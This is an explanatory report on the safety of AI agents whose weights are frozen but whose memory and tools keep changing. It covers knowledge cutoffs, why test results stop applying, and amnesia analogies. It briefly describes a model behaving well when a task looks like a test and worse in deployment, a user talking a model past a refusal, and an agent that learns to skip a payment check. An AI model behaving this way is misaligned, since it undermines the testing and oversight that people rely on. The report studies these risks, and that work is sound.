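# AI Agents with Frozen Weights: Safety When a Deployed Model Cannot Learn

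## What is fixed in a deployed model and what can still change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities, and a developer sets them by training. A training program feeds the network large amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Further training on instructions and on people's preferences between answers turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and declines some requests. The same weights hold both the chemistry the model has learned and its tendency to refuse to help a poisoner.

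Training normally stops when the developer deploys the model, that is, releases it for people to use. Conversations with the model then don't change its weights. Weights that stay unchanged after release are called frozen weights. Most AI agents also have frozen weights. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act over many steps, such as browsing the web, running programs, editing files and sending messages.

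Frozen weights matter for safety because they should preserve the good behavior a developer found when testing the model before release. But as the world changes, an agent that cannot learn acts on increasingly outdated information. Developers have responded by adding search, notes and other kinds of memory outside the weights. These additions help keep the agent's information current, but they also mean that the deployed system is no longer quite the one the developer tested.

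A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing about the world. In principle, a developer could keep training a released model on newer text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025), a benchmark for how recent a model's knowledge is, explains why major updates are rare. They can be impractical for large models, and training on new data can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. So developers mostly release a new model and leave the old one unchanged.

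A model also draws on its context, the text it receives for one run: instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of any tools. Developers measure context in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the current Claude models accept up to a million tokens, about the length of several long novels. A model can pick up a new fact, a house style or the rules of an invented game from its context and apply them. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the weights don't change. The context is lost when the run ends unless software has saved a copy.

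### A formula for an agent with notes

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give a compact description of an agent that learns from experience while its weights stay frozen:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, including anything the user has typed, and y is the output, which may be an answer or an action. The model, π, is a function from input to output, and its weights, θ, determine that function. M is a store of notes outside the model, and M(x) is the few notes that the software selects as relevant to the task. The square brackets mean that the software joins the task and these notes into one text, called the context.

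After each task, the software condenses the record of what the agent did and any feedback into a short note, called an "experience unit", and adds it to M. When a new task arrives, it searches M and puts the best matches beside x. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent retrieved three such notes at each step. The software has to be selective because M can grow without limit but the context window is finite, and because context costs money. At Anthropic's list price of $8 per million input tokens, filling the window of Claude Fable 5.2 once costs $8.

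Each kind of learning changes a different part of the formula. More training changes θ. Telling the model something changes x, but only for that run. Saving a note changes M, which changes the context of every later task that retrieves the note. A better search rule changes which notes M(x) contains, even if the stored notes stay the same.

Freezing θ fixes only the function. The function's output still depends on its inputs, including the store, so two copies of a model with identical weights can act differently because their stores differ. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish an offline setting, in which the store is completed before use and then stays fixed, from an online setting, in which the agent keeps writing to the store and so keeps changing as people use it.

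Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, use different names for the same parts. Their "core model" corresponds to π_θ, their "working memory" to the context, and their "long-term memory" to M. They distinguish in-weight learning, which changes θ, from in-context learning, which changes only what the model reads. They observe that most work on adapting agents relies on in-context learning and assumes a frozen model. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, similarly observe that the field largely treats lasting learning as a problem of managing context.

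Dorovatas and colleagues think this will not be enough. They argue that performance falls as contexts grow, that a memory store must either keep growing or lose detail through compression, and that a model with frozen weights cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its environment. They propose an agent that learns quickly through its notes and periodically trains the accumulated lessons into its weights. Their position paper does not test this design, so it is better evidence of what current systems lack than of what would work instead.

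### Three meanings of "cannot update its beliefs"

In this report, a model believes a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. Its values are what its choices show it aims for or treats as important. Neither term implies anything about inner experience.

Information in a conversation can change a deployed model's view. If a user pastes in a news report, the model's later answers in that session will usually take account of it.

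They may mean that the change disappears when the session ends. This is true of a bare model, which starts the next session with an empty context and returns to its old answer. It is not true of a model with a memory scaffold (software that writes, keeps, condenses and retrieves notes from earlier sessions), at least on matters the notes cover.

Or they may mean that the weights never record the change. This is true of every model with frozen weights, however good its notes. The old fact stays in the weights, along with everything training connected to it, and the note has to override it again in every new session.

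Much confusion about frozen models comes from mixing up these meanings. A chatbot that accepts a correction today may not recall it next week, and even if it does, its weights may be exactly the same as when it was released.

### A new minister

Suppose a model's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, and in August a country appoints a new health minister. In November a user asks for a letter to the minister about hospital waiting times.

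With the bare model, the letter goes to the wrong person because the model has a stale belief, an assumption that was true at the cutoff but no longer is. The request doesn't look like a question about recent events, so the model may well give no warning. Every user who makes the same request gets much the same mistake for as long as the model stays in service.

If the user adds "the minister is now Ms Okafor" to the prompt, the model writes the letter correctly, along with any follow-up in the same session. The correction lasts until the session closes and helps only that user, who had to know the fact already.

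With retrieval, software supplies the correction instead of the user. It searches a news site or a document store and places what it finds in the context. The correction again lasts for one session, but the agent can repeat the search in the next session, and anyone whose product includes the search tool benefits. The tool may be unavailable, however. Anthropic notes in its overview that an administrator can disable web search for a whole organisation. The agent must also run the search. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results.

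In a real case of the underlying error, they asked Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, whether blood lead levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model answered from older and less protective American standards and expressed no doubt that its knowledge was current. It did not mention that the European Union had made that value its biological limit in February 2024, four months after the model's likely cutoff. The European change did not invalidate the American standards, so the answer was incomplete more than false, but that difference would hardly matter to a factory doctor in Poland, who needs to know the European limit.

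A saved note lasts longer. If the memory scaffold writes "health minister since August 2026: Okafor" to its store, the software can retrieve the name in later sessions until somebody edits or deletes the note. The note benefits every user or agent that shares the store, which may be one account holder or fifty agents at a ministry's press office. But when Okafor resigns, both the weights and the note will be out of date. Notes can also record poor lessons. *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, found that agents often overfit to what they have just observed.

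The remaining option is to train the new fact into the weights. Everyone who uses the updated version then gets the fact without a prompt, search or note, until further training disturbs it. People who run an older version or their own copy of the weights do not get the change. Changing the weights can also affect unrelated knowledge and behavior, which is one reason developers do not do it every time a fact changes.

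### Five parts that can learn

An agent has five parts that can receive an update and keep it during deployment.

- The **weights** change through further training, whether on fresh text, on corrected answers or on rewards for success in real tasks.
- The **context** changes with everything the agent reads or writes. It counts as a lasting change only if the session itself lasts, as when an agent works for weeks with its earlier attempts still in view.
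- The **memory bank** is the store M of the formula. Its contents may be plain text, which people can read, or stored activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from a text and can load again later. People cannot read those.
- The **scaffold** is the program that calls the model. It decides when the agent plans, when it searches, what goes into the notes and how many copies of the model share a job.
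- The **tools** are the agent's means of acting on other systems. An agent that writes a script for cleaning up spreadsheets and keeps it for next time has learned something, although neither its weights nor its notes have changed.

The formula of Zhao and colleagues has no symbol for the scaffold or the tools, but the scaffold assembles the text inside the brackets, and the tools supply some of that text and turn y into an effect on the world. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how much a model's surroundings matter. It describes the two products as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to anyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

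Continual learning is the persistent updating of a system while it is deployed, through any of these five parts. Whether a system does this is close to a yes-or-no question, but how well it does so varies with how much it gains from a few experiences and how much it forgets in the process. How long updates persist also varies, since a lesson needs to last only as long as it is useful. The updates may come from people, as when an engineer edits a file of house rules, or from the agent's own notes.

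Under this definition, a frozen model with a notebook is a continual learner, though usually a weak one. For an agent to be unable to learn in deployment, all five parts would have to be fixed, and few commercial agents of late 2026 are built that way.

### Memory in the products of late 2026

ChatGPT shows how far an assistant's memory can develop without any change to the weights. OpenAI added "saved memories" in April 2024, according to a Chinese news story, IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026). At first, ChatGPT mostly recorded what users explicitly asked it to remember. In April 2025, OpenAI added Dreaming, a background process that searches past chats and organises what seems relevant to the user. A new version followed in June 2026 to address memories that were wrong or out of date.

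Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the new version of ChatGPT's memory revises memories as time passes. According to the article, paying users in the United States got it first, and free users would follow within weeks. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, expected free users to notice the improvement most.

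ChatGPT users have two memory settings, described in OpenAI help text that the Chinese portal Sina reposted in July as *“引用已保存的记忆”如何工作?* (2026). One lets ChatGPT refer to saved memories, which are details such as a name or a diet that the user asked it to keep. The other lets it refer to chat history, which includes anything from past conversations. A user who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when asking about lunch. With chat history on, software selects part of what later sessions will contain, and nobody has to decide that a remark is worth keeping.

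Coding agents keep a simpler kind of memory in files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions and lessons about a project, and skill files, which describe how to do particular jobs. People and agents can both write to these files, and a programmer can open them to read them.

Developers still rarely update a model's weights using data from ordinary use, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained its Composer model on such data as often as every five hours. Customers of the largest models often cannot change the weights at all. For example, OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not support fine-tuning (extra training that a customer can order), according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

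### How old the knowledge is

Five recent models from the two companies had stated cutoffs between two and six months before release. If the developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the gaps below are measured from the last day of that month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | just over 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
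| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | just over 4 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |

A newer version does not always have newer knowledge. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same stated cutoff. Anthropic publishes the dates for its older models on their specification pages, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and lists June 2026 for Fable 5.2 in its overview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) gives its release date. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList provides the cutoff, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) confirms the release date.

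The gap is smallest at release and grows for as long as the model stays in use. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. In mid-2026 the company's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, still listed Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023.

A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what it knows. Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. They asked each model the questions and had another model score the answers from 0 to 2. They then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average score dropped.

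The scores for xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell, in line with its declared cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped sharply in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025, but there was also a smaller drop in February 2023, from 1.25 to 0.93. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may mark the end of a first stage of training, with only selective additions afterwards. Caution could explain part of that drop, because the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 29% to 47% at the same point. The scores for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B dropped only once, in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

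Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the drop in its scores.

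## The argument that fixed weights keep a model safe

In exchange for knowledge that goes out of date, frozen weights give developers a model that stays as they left it. The usual life of a language model has four steps, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026): train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens, but the safety argument depends on it. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

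1. Safety training is the last change the developer makes to the weights.
2. The developer tests the model after making that change.
3. Nothing that happens in use can alter the weights.
4. Therefore the model people use is the model the developer tested, and a session that goes wrong leaves no trace in it.

The argument is that a model with fixed weights should be as safe a year after testing as it was when the tests ended, even if its safety training didn't work perfectly.

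Suppose a user asks for working attack code, gets a refusal, and replies "I'm a security professional". The model may give in. If its weights are frozen, this affects only that conversation, and the next person to ask meets the same initial refusal. The Oxford initiative describes what could happen if the model instead kept training on whatever satisfied its users. Most people who push back have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of conversations the model would learn to refuse everyone less often, even though nobody had attacked it.

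In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) call this benefit of frozen weights the "last-mover advantage". The safety team is the last to shape the weights, so no later training can undo its work. If a model keeps learning in use, its customers, the web pages it reads and the tasks it is rewarded for can all change the weights after the safety team has finished.

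Samuel Knoche wrote in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that many alignment techniques assume frozen weights. Developers shape a model's behavior during training and then red-team it, trying to provoke failures before release. Both kinds of work are finished when the model ships. Knoche points out that it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed model is safe on every input. If the model changes its own weights during use, the people checking it have no clear point at which to stop.

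Whoever controls the weights has this advantage, and that may not be the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models with a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text. The safeguard soon stopped working, even though the text was unrelated to it.

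### What developers gain from moving last

The most direct benefit of fixed weights is that test results stay relevant. If a government institute tests a model and publishes a report, the report will describe the model the public uses until the next update. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and often an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. According to the paper, the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing this certification, more than the computing time.

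Some laws also treat a model as a finished product. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which apply certain rules based on how much computing power was used in training. Training compute is a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model gains more of them in use. How long a test result stays valid also depends on how often the developer updates the model. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, which leaves little time to audit each version thoroughly.

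Frozen weights also help developers who filter training data. Filtering keeps the model from learning dangerous material during training, and freezing the weights keeps it from absorbing that material later. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. Their software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject than an unfiltered model and did about as well on others. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

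The filtered models did much better when the missing information was in their context. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A search tool or a saved note can therefore supply what the filter removed, even though the weights stay frozen. Subramani and colleagues think filtering still helps today because a model can take in and combine only a limited amount of information through its context, whereas an agent that could learn permanently could work through all the hidden material. A malicious user could also present that material one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a file of training examples that a provider can scan as a whole.

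In defence of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model a search tool can usually read the search results without the model, so the model adds little. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, which could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. Both replies are weaker when the agent can build up its own store, because it may then collect and condense material that no user would have had the patience to assemble.

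The third gain is the ability to reset the model. A bare model with frozen weights returns to its tested state whenever a session ends. With a memory scaffold, somebody must clear or roll back the store, but that only means deleting files. The Oxford initiative contrasts deleting a harmful document with removing a harmful pattern from the weights, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, adds that a reset is useful because the system did not start out badly misaligned.

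Liu and colleagues show that a model's tests can stop being valid even when the developer can still reset the model. Many released models store each weight as one of sixteen values, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. Any number between two of these values gets rounded. Liu and colleagues trained new facts into a model by moving each weight only within the range that rounds to the same stored value. On published models, this method taught 83–99% of a set of real facts. Rounding the weights again restored the released file exactly, so an operator could withdraw the update at any time. But Liu and colleagues do not claim that the original safety checks cover the updated model, because it computes a different function.

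### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Even if a model never changes, a test can only say so much about it. Suppose a developer runs an agent through 3,000 independent trials and it never leaks a password. If the true chance of a leak is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, the developer looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

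(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 trials, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications.

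An agent at the upper limit would leak a password 1,000 times in a million sessions. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. An agent that leaks a password once in 10,000 sessions has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a leak, and it would leak about 100 passwords in a million sessions. The developer would need three million clean trials to lower the upper limit to one leak per million sessions.

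The trials must also be independent. A developer who runs 30 scenarios 100 times each gets 3,000 results. But if the agent's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, those results are evidence about only 30 situations, and the agent could still mishandle up to about 10% of the situations it will meet.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same mismatch in real products. Tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that the model would fail on it, which they call the elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it failed. A model that refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 would probably pass an ordinary test on it, but here the query counts as a small risk.

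The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

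This method is useful to someone defending frozen weights, because a tester can put the same query to the same function as often as necessary. It gives a developer much more information than a simple pass or fail. However, a tenfold error is still large if a single failure would be a disaster, and the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can partly correct for a difference between the two distributions, but not for changes over time.

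### How memory changes the test

The rule of three needs the same assumption. For an agent with notes, the relevant distribution is over whole contexts, not just users' requests. In the formula y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), the requests x may be the kind the developer tested, while the retrieved notes M(x) are different. The store is usually empty or small during testing, but it may contain thousands of notes after six months of work.

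Suppose the agent with 3,000 clean trials never leaks a password when its memory store is empty. Six months later, one session in ten retrieves an old note about logging in to a service, and the agent leaks a password in 2% of those sessions. The overall rate is now 0.2%, twice the upper limit from the test, even though the developer calculated that limit correctly and wasn't unlucky. These numbers are invented, but Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured a rise of this kind in *Remembering More, Risking More*, holding the weights and test questions constant.

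In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call the property that testers rely on "temporal and user invariance", meaning that the same input leads to the same outputs with the same probabilities at any time and for any user. They call a system frozen only if everything inside it that affects its output, including notes as well as weights, stays as it was at release. By that definition, an agent with frozen weights and a growing store of notes is not a frozen system. They say developers would ideally retest such a system after every change, but this is infeasible when each user's copy changes often and in its own way.

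The Oxford initiative, by contrast, excludes retrieval and chat memory from its warning, arguing that the weights stay the same and an operator can delete a bad document. This is a good point about repair, but the operator has to find the document first, and until then the agent is acting on contexts that the developer never tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore have the better argument about whether the original test still applies.

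Mallen doubts that it would be enough to fill the store before testing, for example by having another model write thousands of plausible notes. Developers might make a synthetic store as large as a real one, but they could not easily reproduce the long chain of events that determines which notes a real store contains.

Suppose an agent processes invoices. In its first week, it notes that small bills from regular suppliers can skip the second check, because this saved time and caused no trouble. Later sessions retrieve the note and follow it, and the agent treats the shortcut as normal when it writes new notes. When the scaffold condenses the store, it merges these notes into a general rule. Another note, about a regular supplier whose bank details turned out to be false, rarely matches a search and eventually drops out. By the sixth month, the store contains an unqualified rule that no person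 wrote, without the note that gave a reason to doubt it.

A tester could write that rule into a synthetic store, but only after guessing that it would emerge. To discover it without guessing, the tester would have to run the agent through months of realistic work, with suppliers who react to what it does. The tester would also need more than one run, because a different first week could lead to a different store. Mallen also points out that a deployment may be far larger than the developer's budget for auditing, so some changes may appear only after more use than the developer could test.

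Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless propose simulations of this kind, in which an agent goes through long controlled histories and testers regularly pause its learning to measure its behavior. They acknowledge that tiny early differences may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. They also acknowledge that an agent may settle into one of several lasting patterns, for example because retrieving certain notes makes it more likely to retrieve them again. A hundred simulated histories that all end well would then be weak evidence about a real history that started differently.

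This case is still theoretical. Neither Mallen nor Subramani and colleagues measured how much results differ between synthetic and real stores, and Mallen calls the larger danger, misaligned values spreading through memory, speculative. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that ordinary audits will be good enough for agents whose memories are text and can make them differ only to a limited degree from the tested version.

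Frozen weights also allow a partial remedy. If only the store has changed since release, a tester can attach a copy of a real store to the original model and rerun the old trials, without having to simulate the store's history. But this can be done only after the agent has been in use, and the result applies only to the store as it was when copied. Mallen notes that repeated audits are burdensome, partly because the people who would do them may already be busy with the next model.

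### A fixed function can still do harm

Even without memory, frozen weights fix only how a model maps inputs to actions, so its behavior can still change when its inputs do. For example, a model could act carefully when a task looks like a test and less carefully otherwise. It would then do well in every trial and badly in use, with the same weights. It could also behave safely for a year until somebody finds a prompt that triggers unsafe behavior and that no tester tried.

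A defender can reply that a fixed mapping can at least be studied. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, investigators who have the logs can give the same context to the same weights, changing one sentence at a time to see which changes affect what the agent does. If the weights changed every day, they would first have to recover the version that caused the harm. The Oxford initiative adds that they would then have to work out whether the cause was the original training, something the model learned later, or both. This is a real advantage, though it helps mainly after something has gone wrong.

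Freezing also preserves flaws. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that was rewarded for a "Nerdy" conversational style and, as a side effect, brought up goblins more often. That was harmless, but training can also leave a model with a habit of approving unsafe code or trusting anyone who claims to be a doctor. Every copy of the model then has the same habit. Fifty copies are more likely than fifty human colleagues to make the same mistake and to approve it when they check each other's work, because people think differently from one another.

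Developers often respond to a known flaw by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, but the flaw stays in the weights until they retrain the model. Subramani and colleagues think a system that learns continually might be easier to correct. If it handled a new situation badly, its developer could quickly train it to do better, which might be more robust than adding a line to the prompt. They add that a method that teaches a model new skills well may not teach it values equally well.

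Defenders of frozen weights reply that a shared flaw is easier to find and fix. A good report from one user reveals a problem in every copy, and the developer can test a single correction before sending it to everyone. If each copy learned separately, each could develop its own flaws, and one user's report might reveal nothing about the other copies. Fast updates also spread bad lessons as quickly as good ones. The case for freezing is therefore strongest when the remaining flaws are mild and the developer retrains often, and much weaker when users must wait months for a version that fixes a serious flaw.

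The facts a model relies on can also change while its values stay constant. Suppose a model consistently puts its users' security first, and at its knowledge cutoff experts recommend a certain software library for protecting passwords. Two months later, criminals take control of the library and add code that steals the passwords. The model still has the priorities the developer tested for, but when a programmer asks it for a secure login page, it installs the compromised library because that was the safest option in its training data.

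A defender of fixed weights would call this a factual error and recommend a search tool. Training the new fact into the model could be worse because, as the Oxford initiative stresses, no barrier protects the safety training from other updates. Knoche is concerned that new learning could shift a model's concepts, such as those of deception and harm. The model might then keep its rule against causing harm but no longer recognise that a request it used to refuse is harmful.

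A model's concepts can also fail because they stay the same. A model that refuses to help with fraud learned to recognise it from examples that predate its training cutoff. If criminals invent a new scheme that resembles an ordinary loyalty programme, the model may help write advertisements for it, even though it still refuses requests it recognises as fraud.

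## What people with amnesia show about learning and general ability

A model that cannot learn about a new kind of fraud may still reason well about what it already knows. Some people with brain injuries have a similar condition, called anterograde amnesia. They form few or no lasting memories of events after the injury, but they can still talk, reason and recall much of their earlier lives. Writers on AI often compare frozen models to these patients. The comparison helps with the question of how much general ability survives when a person can't form new lasting memories.

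Most of the cases involve damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe of the brain. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, memory of particular events such as yesterday's lunch, from semantic memory, knowledge of facts such as the capital of France.

### H.M. and other surgical patients

In September 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from H.M., a young factory worker with severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes his condition 19 months later. H.M. gave the date as March 1953, and he denied that anyone had spoken to him, though he had just been talking to another doctor. Once he started a new task, he could no longer recall the previous one, and he didn't recognise a test when the examiner repeated it.

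His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and the examiners found no deficits in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. His memory quotient, which is also on a scale where 100 is average, was only 67. The same paper covers nine other patients, most of whom had the operation for psychosis. Five of the ten have both scores:

| Patient | Tissue removed | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
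| H.M. | Both sides, 8 cm back | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Both sides, about 5.5 cm back | 122 | 70 |
| M.R. | Both sides, about 5 cm back | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | Both sides, 4 cm back, sparing the hippocampus | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | One side only, 9 cm back | 93 | 90 |

I.S. had a long history of psychosis and electroshock treatment, but her memory was excellent. This suggests that the loss of the hippocampal region on both sides caused the other patients' amnesia. D.C., a doctor, had been in one hospital for six weeks when he said he had arrived the night before.

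H.M. also kept his intelligence. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71–72, more than forty years after the operation. It also describes deficits in his language, so his stable IQ does not show that all his abilities other than memory were intact.

H.M. could still acquire some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had ever done it. Psychologists usually take this as evidence that motor skills depend on a separate memory system. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, so he also relied on facts he had just heard. An agent with frozen weights also gets its instructions again in each session. But H.M. got better with practice, while the agent's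 weights stay the same however often it does a task.

### Growing up with amnesia

H.M. had 27 years of ordinary learning before his amnesia, so his case shows that general ability can survive amnesia, but not that it can develop in someone who already has amnesia. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) described three patients with damage to both hippocampi. One was injured at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

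Later work found the same pattern in a larger group. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews a study of 18 such patients with a mean IQ of 95 and a mean memory quotient of 61. The best-known patient, Jon, once climbed 171 steps out of an underground station because the lift was broken. When he reached the laboratory, he told the researchers that he had taken the lift, because he always did. He had learned that he usually took the lift, but he could not recall the trip he had just made.

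Jon scored slightly better than eight undergraduates on general knowledge. When researchers taught him and the students new facts, the students needed about three attempts to recall them reliably, while Jon recalled only half of them after six. Twelve weeks later the gap was much smaller because the students had forgotten much of what they had learned. Jon recalled 17% of the facts from the first session, compared with 20% for the students, and 33% of those from the second, compared with 41%.

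So these patients can learn facts, but they need repetition, which makes them a poor model of a system that learns nothing after release. Jon's slow learning is more like the training a language model receives before release, which includes many versions of the same fact. People who become amnesic as adults seem less able to learn this way. One patient, PS, who lost oxygen to the brain at 40, kept her old vocabulary but did worse than healthy people on words and celebrities that had appeared after her injury. Elward and Vargha-Khadem think a young brain may be able to reorganise itself in ways an adult brain can't.

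Researchers also disagree about how normal the early cases are. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* notes that the three original patients still had hippocampi 43–61% of normal size, although a reduction of about 40% may already mean almost all the neurons are gone. It also questions whether the patients learn facts in quite the normal way.

### Decisions that need experience

IQ tests mostly present self-contained problems. Many patients with amnesia do badly on other tasks, where it helps to build up an impression over time.

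In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose cards from four decks. Some decks offer large wins but larger losses in the long run, while others offer smaller wins but produce a net gain. Gupta, Duff and colleagues (2009), in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, gave the task to five patients with damage to both hippocampi and a mean memory score of 63. Healthy players gradually came to prefer the good decks, but the patients never did, with or without a six-second wait between cards.

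But some patients learn the task. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes SL, a man with profound amnesia after a stroke, who played about as well as healthy people in three weekly sessions. He couldn't recall the earlier sessions or recognise the examiner. The same review cites a study in which only two of eleven patients came to prefer the good decks, so SL looks like an exception. But his case shows that a person can learn from wins and losses without remembering them.

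Amnesia can affect even choices that require no new learning. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) compared six patients with amnesia to 14 healthy people. The patients' verbal IQs ranged from 88 to 131 and their general memory scores from 49 to 86. Everyone rated how much they wanted various familiar foods, then chose between pairs of them. In a separate task, they judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow.

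The patients judged the dots about as quickly and accurately as the healthy group. But they took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices matched their own ratings less closely. They still usually picked the food they had rated higher, so they had not forgotten what they liked. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus helps people compare options by recalling relevant details, such as how a snack would taste. If so, the damage impaired the patients' deliberation directly, and we can infer little from the result about a language model, which has no such damage.

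### A worker who cannot learn on the job

Seth Herd applies these cases to AI in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. Herd argues that a person with plenty of knowledge who couldn't learn anything new could do simple office work from written instructions but would be hard to employ for most knowledge work. He concludes that developers will build agents that learn on the job because they would be worth much more than agents that don't.

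Herd's example is data entry. An ordinary clerk gradually notices which errors are common, and a supervisor has to mention only once that people tend to swap two particular fields. A worker with amnesia needs ever longer instructions to cover every case, and Herd says that developers who try this with agents find it equally maddening. If an agent needs an hour of computation to find out how a company files its reports, the company also won't want to pay for that hour every day, or risk the agent getting it wrong the next time.

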